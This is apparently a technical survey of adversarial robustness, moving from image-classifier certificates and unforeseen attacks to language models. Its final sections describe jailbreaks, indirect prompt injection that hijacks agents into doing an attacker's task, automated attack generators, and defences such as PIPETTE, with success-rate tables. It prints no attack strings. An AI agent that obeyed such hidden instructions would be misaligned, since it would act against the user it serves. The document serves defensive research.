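Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives this simpler form.

For example, if σ is 0.25 on a 0–1 pixel scale and 90% of the noisy copies get the same class, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The proof works because a perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and after a small shift the new distribution still largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. A shift of 0.25, one standard deviation, then lowers the class's share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.32 lowers it to 50%. No network can do worse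 than this, however many local maxima its loss has, so the certificate covers every point within the radius without testing any of them.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, because there are infinitely many possible noisy copies. The procedure therefore has two stages, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes:

1. Classify a first set of noisy copies to find the most common class.
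2. Classify a second, separate set and use the share with that class to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A.

The radius is σΦ⁻¹ of this lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87 and the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.28. The certificate then holds with high probability rather than certainty. Large radii need many more copies. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) puts the number needed to certify a radius of 4σ at about 100,000 for a single image.

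Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise images through the noise. Increasing σ allows larger radii but lowers accuracy further. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 includes perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.25, the network would have to give the same class to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1, 96% would be enough, but noise that strong hides most of the image.

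Certified results on CIFAR-10 have therefore used smaller budgets. For example, Carmon's team reported a certified accuracy of 63.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2. Their adversarially trained network had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget four times as large, though that accuracy was not certified. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

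On MNIST, an easier dataset, the accuracy measured under attack can be close to the accuracy guaranteed by a proof. The MNIST network that best resisted AutoAttack had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so it is unknown whether the network can be fooled on at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits.

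A certificate applies only to the set named in its proof. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, so the change has an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. This is more than five times the certified radius of 0.32 in the earlier example, so that certificate does not cover it.

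## Attacks of a kind the model was not trained on

A defender must choose a set of perturbations before training, and an attacker can then look for changes outside it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of adverts. Even a perfect inner maximisation would not help against such changes, because it searches only the chosen set.

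### Two classifiers that ℓ∞ training cannot tell apart

Take two linear classifiers with the weights u = (1, 1, 1, 1) and v = (4, 0, 0, 0). For an input of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) with label 1, both have a margin of 1. An attacker can lower the margin by at most the budget times the dual norm of the weights:

| Budget | Largest drop for u | Largest drop for v |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
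| ℓ2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ℓ1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, the two classifiers have the same worst-case loss on this example, so training against that budget does not favour u over v. If the first input predicts the class slightly better than the others, training may even favour v. An ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget of 0.4 on the first input, which lowers v's margin from 1 to −0.6 and changes its prediction. The margin of u falls only to 0.6.

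In the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors, protection against attacks in one norm did extend to attacks in another when the perturbation budget was small, probably because the gradients were more like u than v.

### Larger budgets, other norms, warps and colours

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD on one set of perturbations and tested them on that set combined with another. An image counts as correct only if neither attack fools the network, so any drop in accuracy below the second row of the table comes from images on which only the new attack fools the network. ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet, and the ℓ∞ budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

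| Test | CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ2 (0.5) | CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ (8) | ImageNette, trained on ℓ∞ (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.5% | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Training set of attacks | 66.7% | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| With ℓ∞ of 12 | 6.4% | 28.1% | 32.4% |
| With ℓ2 of 1 | 34.7% | 24.9% | 49.6% |
| With spatial warps | 0.8% | 4.4% | 34.3% |
| With colour shifts | 66.5% | 47.5% | 49.6% |
| With all of these | 0.3% | 2.5% | 25.7% |

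Ordinary adversarial training already protected against colour shifts, which fooled almost no additional images. Spatial warps, which move pixels slightly, defeated both CIFAR-10 networks almost completely. A warp can look harmless but be a very large perturbation by any pixel norm. Moving a black shape on a white background by one pixel, for example, changes the pixels along its edge by the full range, and rotations have the same effect.

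Image size also matters. On ImageNette, the ℓ2 attack added nothing to the ℓ∞ attack, probably because a perturbation of length 1 spreads over many more pixels. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report a similar pattern in *Learning to Verify* for a detector, a second network that rejects images when the classifier's prediction appears unreliable. They trained the detector only on PGD perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, then attacked it and the classifier together.

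On CIFAR-10, 57.2% of successful PGD attacks on the classifier also got past the detector. Two other ℓ∞ attacks, neither used in training, got past it at similar rates, 57.5% and 57.1%. But an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3 got past it 95.6% of the time. The detector therefore generalised much better to new attack methods within the same set of allowed perturbations than to a different set.

On STL-10, the ℓ2 attack succeeded only 37.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for PGD. Image size is a likely reason for the reversal. STL-10 images have 96 pixels per side, so a perturbation of length 3, spread evenly, changes each value by less than 5, which is within the training budget. In a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about 14.

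### Snow, polygons and other unforeseen attacks

To test changes that look nothing like pixel noise, Kang and colleagues wrote attacks that optimise the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness and direction of individual snowflakes. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks at a particular strength. The final test used six attacks: ℓ1 perturbations, warps, fog, snow, patterned noise, and changes to the image's JPEG encoding.

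The score compares a network's accuracy against an attack with that of the best networks trained on that attack. If the network averages 30% accuracy over six strengths of the attack and the best networks average 60%, its score is 50. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
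| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training with a moderate ℓ∞ budget tripled the network's average score on attacks it was not trained on. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to every other attack in the table, a decline that testing only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed. Training on ℓ2 perturbations transferred best, with large gains on every unforeseen attack except fog.

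Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a revised version of the paper and reported plain accuracies instead of relative scores. Their eight main attacks include rings like wood grain, horizontal bars with shifted colours ("glitch"), and overlaid coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"). The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on ℓ∞ (8) | Trained on ℓ2 (5) |
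|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 4 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

People did far better. In a multiple-choice test, the majority vote of four raters was correct for 91.2% of attacked images and 95.4% of clean ones, so the attacks mostly left the class recognisable.

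Average accuracy across attacks also overstates a network's robustness, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. Polygons alone reduced the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks to below 1%.

Adversarial training helps only when an attacker optimises the settings of the effect. With random settings for the same eight effects, the ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.2% accurate and the ℓ2-trained one only 43.2%. The adversarially trained networks also had higher error than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C. This was not true of the networks of Yi and colleagues, but their ordinary network was unusually weak.

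DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, averaged 27.7% accuracy on the eight attacks without having been adversarially trained, twice the figure for the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50. The 27.7% is probably too high. DINOv2 was 15.3% accurate under the ℓ∞ PGD attack, but its accuracy fell to zero when Kaufmann and his co-authors used two of AutoAttack's components. The eight new attacks also rely on PGD to find their settings, so a stronger search might lower accuracy on them too.

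### Training on several sets at once

A defender who expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, considered two ways to do this. The average strategy runs every attack on each image and minimises the mean of the resulting losses. The worst-case strategy minimises only the largest loss. If one attack produces a loss of 0.5 and another a loss of 2, the average strategy trains on both by minimising their mean, 1.25, while the worst-case strategy trains only on the second.

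Neither strategy can succeed if the sets conflict. The problem that Tsipras and his co-authors constructed, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, provides an example. Let one attacker change every feature by up to 0.06, and let another make changes with an ℓ1 norm of at most 2. A classifier can easily resist either of them alone:

- The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate.
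- The ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, which uses up the budget. A classifier that adds up the weak features is still 99.9% accurate, because a change of 2 hardly matters to a sum that averages 300.

No classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example from class 1. Its strong feature still usually equals 1, but its weak features now lean towards −1. An example from class −1 looks the same after the ℓ1 attacker flips its strong feature. The classifier must give both examples the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, which a classifier could also achieve by guessing.

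Real networks may not face such a sharp conflict, but Kang's team gained little from combining attacks. Using the worst-case strategy with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations took twice the computation of ℓ2 training, and the best average score on the six unforeseen attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations together was worse than training on ℓ1 alone at the same budget.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined several norms in a single attack, multi steepest descent, and trained networks on it. They compared these networks with Tramèr and Boneh's but warned that Tramèr and Boneh's figures might be too high, because that earlier work had not mentioned restarting its attacks from several random points. Restarts could have found more harmful perturbations.

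Other combinations have done better on unforeseen attacks. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) trained a second network to generate the noise used in training, with the aim of resisting several norms. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this method and others on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy, eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
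| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 86.5% | 39.8% |
| Learned noise for several norms | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞, budget 4 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| TRADES with PixMix augmentation | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| ℓ∞, budget 4, with 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |

Learned noise, image augmentation and generated images all raised both clean accuracy and average accuracy across the eight attacks. Improving one therefore does not always lower the other, and robustness may fail to transfer to new attacks partly because the training images are not varied enough. An average can still hide low accuracy on individual attacks, and the eight attacks are only a sample of what an attacker might try.

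### Variation regularisation

Dai and his co-authors looked for a way to limit the damage from attacks that the defender cannot name. Let S be the training set of attacks and T a larger set that contains it. The network consists of a feature extractor h and a classifier g that uses its features. The variation of h over a set N is the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions of an input, averaged over the data:

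$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Suppose that a feature change of length 1 moves the output of g by at most σ, and an output change of length 1 moves the loss by at most ρ. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for any input, the worst version in T and the worst version in S both belong to T. The distance between their features is therefore at most the largest distance that T allows. Multiplying this bound by σ and then by ρ gives a bound on the difference in loss.

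The defender cannot measure V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and his co-authors therefore assume an expansion function s, which increases from zero and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network under consideration. The bound then becomes

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

Lowering the variation on the training set now lowers the bound, whatever T is, as long as such a function exists. In general, none exists for ordinary training, because S contains only the original image, so the variation over S is always zero and gives no information about T.

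The two linear classifiers show how loose the bound can be. With the score as the only feature, u and v both have a variation of 0.8 under the ℓ∞ budget, but under the ℓ1 budget the variation is 0.8 for u and 3.2 for v. An expansion function has to cover v, so it must multiply the training variation by at least 4. For a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this factor is 3,072, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

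The factors measured in trained networks were smaller. Dai and his co-authors computed the variation for 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 networks per training norm. The smallest factor that covered all the copies was 1.72 for moving from an ℓ∞ budget of 8 to 16. Adding ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5 to an ℓ∞ budget of 8 gave a factor of 1.00, so the ℓ2 set never increased the variation. Moving from the ℓ2 set alone to both sets together gave a factor of 16.12, which fits the poor ℓ∞ results of their ℓ2-trained network. These factors describe only the networks tested, and it is unknown whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general.

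Variation regularisation adds λ times the variation over S to the adversarial training loss. PGD searches for the two perturbed versions together, pushing their features as far apart as possible. TRADES has a similar penalty but compares one perturbed version with the clean image. For the CIFAR-10 results below, Dai's team used the network's final scores as features. The last column combines the training set with all the other attacks in their earlier tests.

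| Network and training set | Penalty | Clean | Training set | With warps | With all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | no | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | no | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | no | 85.9% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | yes | 72.7% | 49.9% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

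The penalty raised accuracy under warps by up to 33.6 points, although training never included a warp. The ℓ2-trained network lost only 3.3 points of accuracy on clean images, while the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 10 to 13. An attacker with a choice of methods could still fool every network on at least 85% of images.

### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced pixel norms with an estimate of how different two images look to people. This estimate, LPIPS, compares a trained classifier's hidden values on the two images. Perceptual adversarial training searches for the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. A slightly warped or recoloured image may lie within that distance even if many of its pixels change a lot.

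Dai and colleagues compared this method with and without their penalty on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 as the classifier and AlexNet to compute the distance. The column for all four attacks covers ℓ∞, ℓ2, warps and colour shifts, and the last column shows results under the strongest perceptual attack at a distance of 0.5.

| Training distance | Penalty | Clean | ℓ∞ (8) | Warps | All four attacks | Perceptual attack |
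|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | yes | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | no | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | yes | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

With a training distance of 1, the network classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four attacks. The ℓ2- and ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 networks in the earlier test scored 2.5% or less, against a slightly different mix of attacks. Dai and his co-authors point out that the perceptual set contains a large part of the other sets, so these attacks were not truly unforeseen. The same network was only 9.8% accurate under a perceptual attack at half its training distance, so the training search had missed many harmful images inside its own set.

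The penalty helped most at the smaller distance. It raised accuracy under the four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Kaufmann's team tested both methods on attacks less like those used in training, using 100 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy under the team's eight attacks was 25.0% for ℓ2 training, 26.2% for perceptual training and 29.5% for perceptual training with the penalty. Clean accuracy was 71.6%, 75.0% and 69.4%, in the same order. Both methods still improved on ℓ2 training under attack, but by much less than the CIFAR-10 results might suggest.

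### One network for many budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, also tried to avoid choosing a single attack budget. They trained a network that takes the budget as a second input. A small added network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for the hidden features, and the remaining weights are the same for all budgets. The additions increase the size of a ResNet-18 by 4.6%. During training, they drew budgets at random from a list.

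The next table compares this conditional network with specialists trained at one ℓ∞ budget each. It shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| ResNet-18 | Clean | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 4 | Attack budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, budget 2 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| Specialist, budget 8 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Conditional, given the true budget | 93.9% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
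| Conditional, always given 8 | 87.4% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |
| Conditional, always given 0 | 93.9% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% |

When given the true attack budget, one network matched or beat both specialists throughout. But a defender seldom knows that budget, and when the network was set for no attack, its accuracy fell to 11.7% under an attack with a budget of 8. Always assuming a budget of 8 is safer and still gave better results than the specialist for that budget, but clean accuracy was then 6.5 points below the network's best.

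The advantage also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a conditional WideResNet was 21.8% accurate at a budget of 8, compared with 39.6% for the specialist. The vision experiments varied only the ℓ∞ budget, so they do not show whether a single network could adapt to warps or snow in the same way.

### Whether a broader set would be enough

A defender could in principle close the gaps left by narrow sets by training on a set that includes every change that keeps the class recognisable, but larger sets usually lower clean accuracy. Doubling the perceptual training distance from 0.5 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 71.6%. In Hou and Liu's experiments, raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 0 to 8 lowered it from 95.1% to 84.1%. More data or better methods might reduce this loss, but they cannot remove a conflict like the one between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers.

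The defender would also need a rule for which images belong in the set. Kang and his co-authors require that an unforeseen attack leave the true label unchanged according to a person or a perfect judge. This requirement describes the right set but doesn't give the formula PGD needs to compute gradients and to bring a perturbed image back inside the set.

Having people check altered images during training is impractical. Kaufmann's team paid $0.05 per label and used four raters per image. At that rate, checking one altered version of each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would cost $240,000, and adversarial training needs new versions in every pass.

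Pixel norms are a poor measure of similarity because they can rate a harmless change as larger than one that changes the correct label. Suppose that erasing ten white pixels turns a handwritten 8 into a 3, while shifting the whole digit sideways by one pixel flips 60 pixels between black and white. The erasure has an ℓ2 norm of 3.2 and the shift 7.7. Any ℓ2 budget that allows the shift also allows the erasure, so training with that budget would teach the network to label a 3 as an 8.

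A learned distance can correct some of these mistakes, but it depends on another network's hidden values. An almost invisible perturbation may change those values a lot. The distance will then be large, and the set will exclude an image that people see as unchanged.

People's judgements do not give a sharp boundary either. Kaufmann's raters marked 16.0% of the glitch images as corrupted or ambiguous, compared with 4.2% of the clean images and 0.6% of the JPEG-attack images.

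## Language models, where the set of attacks has no agreed boundary

An image has a fixed number of pixel values, so researchers can at least define a set of permitted changes, even if it is the wrong set. Text has no comparable definition. For example, a limit on the number of edits would allow someone to change one digit in "transfer $100 to Ann", which gives a different instruction. It would exclude a French translation, which changes nearly every word but keeps the request the same.

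In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the language model complies instead of refusing. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for an honest user. The model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but under an injection it has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the rest of the material.

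Nobody can define the full set of attacks on a language model, so adversarial training instead covers either a collection of known attacks or a region around the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text.

### Training on a collection of attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the usual procedure for agents, which are language models that can act, for example by sending emails or making payments:

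1. Set up pairs of tasks in a simulated environment, one that the user wants done and one that the attacker wants done.
2. Train a second language model to write hidden instructions, with a reward each time the agent carries out the attacker's task.
3. Save every instruction that works.
4. Train the agent on material that contains the saved instructions, mixed with clean material.

The last step has two common forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to repeat the actions it took on the same task when the material was clean. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act freely and gives it a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

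The whole collection comes from attacks on the original agent, unlike the perturbations in PGD training, so it cannot include weaknesses that appear only after training.

### Training on a region of activations

The other form needs no attack texts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, build on a version from 2024 that perturbs token embeddings:

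1. Take a harmful request x, an answer y that complies with it, and a refusal y_ref.
2. With the weights fixed, take several gradient steps to find a perturbation δ of the embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.
3. Update the weights to reverse this at the perturbed point.
4. On ordinary requests x′, penalise any change from the original model's predictions.

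If θ₀ stands for the original weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is 2.3 when the harmful answer is ten times as probable as the refusal, and −2.3 when it is a tenth as probable. Without the second term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

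FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings to lower test error, and both limit the size of δ. Hu and colleagues limited only the number of gradient steps, so the region their perturbations can reach has no stated boundary either. It is therefore hard to tell whether a particular prompt's activations fall inside it.

### Word-level changes and inserted content

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) avoided the question of which texts mean the same thing by studying models that score texts. Retrievers and rerankers score passages for a search engine, and reward models score a chatbot's answers. An attack on such a model clearly succeeds if, for example, it makes an irrelevant passage rank first or raises a relevant passage's score by inserting an unrelated sentence.

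They trained each model against several kinds of attack. The next table compares training on simple edits (inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words) with training on inserted content. It gives the average number of search steps an attacker needed to succeed with simple edits (counting failures as 512 steps) and the success rate of attacks that insert sentences.

| Model | Training | Steps needed with simple edits | Success of inserted sentences |
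|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 63 | 31.2% |
| Retriever | Simple edits | 161 | 29.5% |
| Retriever | Inserted content | 64 | 10.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 163 | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 270 | 23.0% |
| Reranker | Inserted content | 112 | 0.2% |
| Reranker | Combined | 273 | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 98 | 2.33% |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 256 | 1.79% |
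| Reward model | Inserted content | 163 | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Combined | 276 | 0.03% |

Training on simple edits more than doubled the effort those edits required, but it gave little protection against inserted sentences and left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to them. Training on inserted content gave the retriever and reranker almost no protection against simple edits. It helped the reward model somewhat, raising the number of steps an attacker needed with simple edits from 98 to 163. PGD training on the embeddings raised that number to 148 and gave all three models only slight protection against inserted sentences.

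The combined training used simple edits, gradient-guided word swaps, inserted content and PGD on the embeddings. It did about as well as the specialised training on both attacks in the table. But an attacker who had up to 512 steps to replace words with plausible alternatives succeeded on at least 92% of texts against every model trained this way.

Adversarial training also acted as a regulariser in this study. PGD training lowered the reranker's loss on clean held-out data from 0.660 to 0.630, and combined training lowered it to 0.640. Tamber and colleagues chose the training strengths partly by this loss, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. On separate benchmarks, combined training raised the retriever's average score from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, but lowered the reward model's from 63.3 to 62.9.

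A chatbot in training acts as another attacker on its reward model, because it learns to produce whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a combined one, which had been trained on a mixture of listed attacks. A language model acting as judge preferred the second chatbot's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that training on the mixture gives some protection against weaknesses that nobody listed.

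### Many attacks that use the same technique

He and colleagues asked whether a more successful attacker supplies better training data. They ran two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

They then trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 pairs of tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks absent from the training data. One attack used fixed texts. The other two rewrote the hidden instruction up to about 250 times per pair in response to what the agent did. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful attack hijacked. The last column gives the results for training on the collection from PIPETTE's own generator.

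| Agent and training | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a worse result than RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups, but the test is too small to show that the larger collection is worse. Three of the differences are only one or two pairs, and even the fourth, between 11 and 19, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that thousands of additional attacks do not necessarily help.

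Some of the low figures may also arise because the agents had become less able to complete any task, including the attacker's. After supervised training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, Llama-8B completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% before.

He and colleagues think that the generators kept reusing a few techniques. Both have a mechanism that encourages variety, but it works on the wording, and a generator can satisfy it by rephrasing the same trick. To test this explanation, they measured how well the techniques in a collection account for attacks outside it:

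1. A language model describes how each attack diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm converts the descriptions into vectors and finds a small set of basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. For each attack outside the collection, a language model rates how fully these techniques explain it. The rating is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

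On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine measurements. PIPETTE's generator reached about 0.60. For each successful attack, it earns an extra reward of 1 minus a score for how well known techniques explain the attack, so a score of 0.9 earns 0.1 and a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. The list of known techniques grows during training without dropping old ones, which stops the generator from returning to them.

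Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to hijack in all four setups. This fits the low-coverage explanation, but size may also have contributed, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause, and that they have not checked the ratings against human judgement.

### PIPETTE's own defence

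PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's task. Training then adds a reward for each token the agent writes. The current model computes the token's probability twice, once with a note to ignore the hidden instruction and once with a note to obey it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.1, before some adjustments. The agent therefore learns which words led it to obey the hidden instruction, whereas a single reward for the whole task cannot distinguish a hijacked agent from one that gave up.

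The next table gives the share of the 40 pairs that each of the two searching attacks hijacked. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give the user's instructions priority.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
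| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The agents could still do ordinary tasks after PIPETTE training. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of them, up from 61.9%, while the two larger models each lost about one percentage point. On Qwen3-4B, most of the protection came from training against varied attacks with plain reinforcement learning, which reduced the success rate of one fixed attack from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token rewards lowered it to 1.4% and raised the share of user tasks completed under that attack from 45.5% to 58.1%.

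These results were measured against a limited attacker. The search used a language model with only 4 billion parameters, stopped after about 250 attempts, and had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. Attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly got past published defences that looked strong in their first tests. The training and test benchmarks also share tools for email, calendars and banking, so the model was tested on new tasks with partly familiar tools.

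### Coverage by generated prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that embedding perturbations thoroughly cover inputs close to each training request but miss requests phrased quite differently. A model trained on these perturbations may resist a carefully optimised attack and still fail when someone rewords or translates the request.

To fill these gaps, they used a diffusion language model, which can take an answer and generate prompts that might have produced it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model. They then applied embedding training to these 1,600 prompts. This resembles the use of generated images to train robust classifiers, but it keeps only the examples that cause harm.

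They measure coverage by the number of different prompts per behaviour. Raising it from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of newly generated prompts against Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. But with the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, the success rate was 61%, so the number of prompts alone is a poor measure of coverage.

The main comparison used a separate set of 100 harmful behaviours. In the table, "generated prompts" are attacks from the same diffusion method. The last column shows how often at least one of five methods succeeded.

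| Model | Training | Optimised text | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | Embedding perturbations | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts only | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B | Both | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Embedding perturbations | 9% | 92% | 93% |
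| Qwen2.5-14B | Both | 5% | 14% | 18% |

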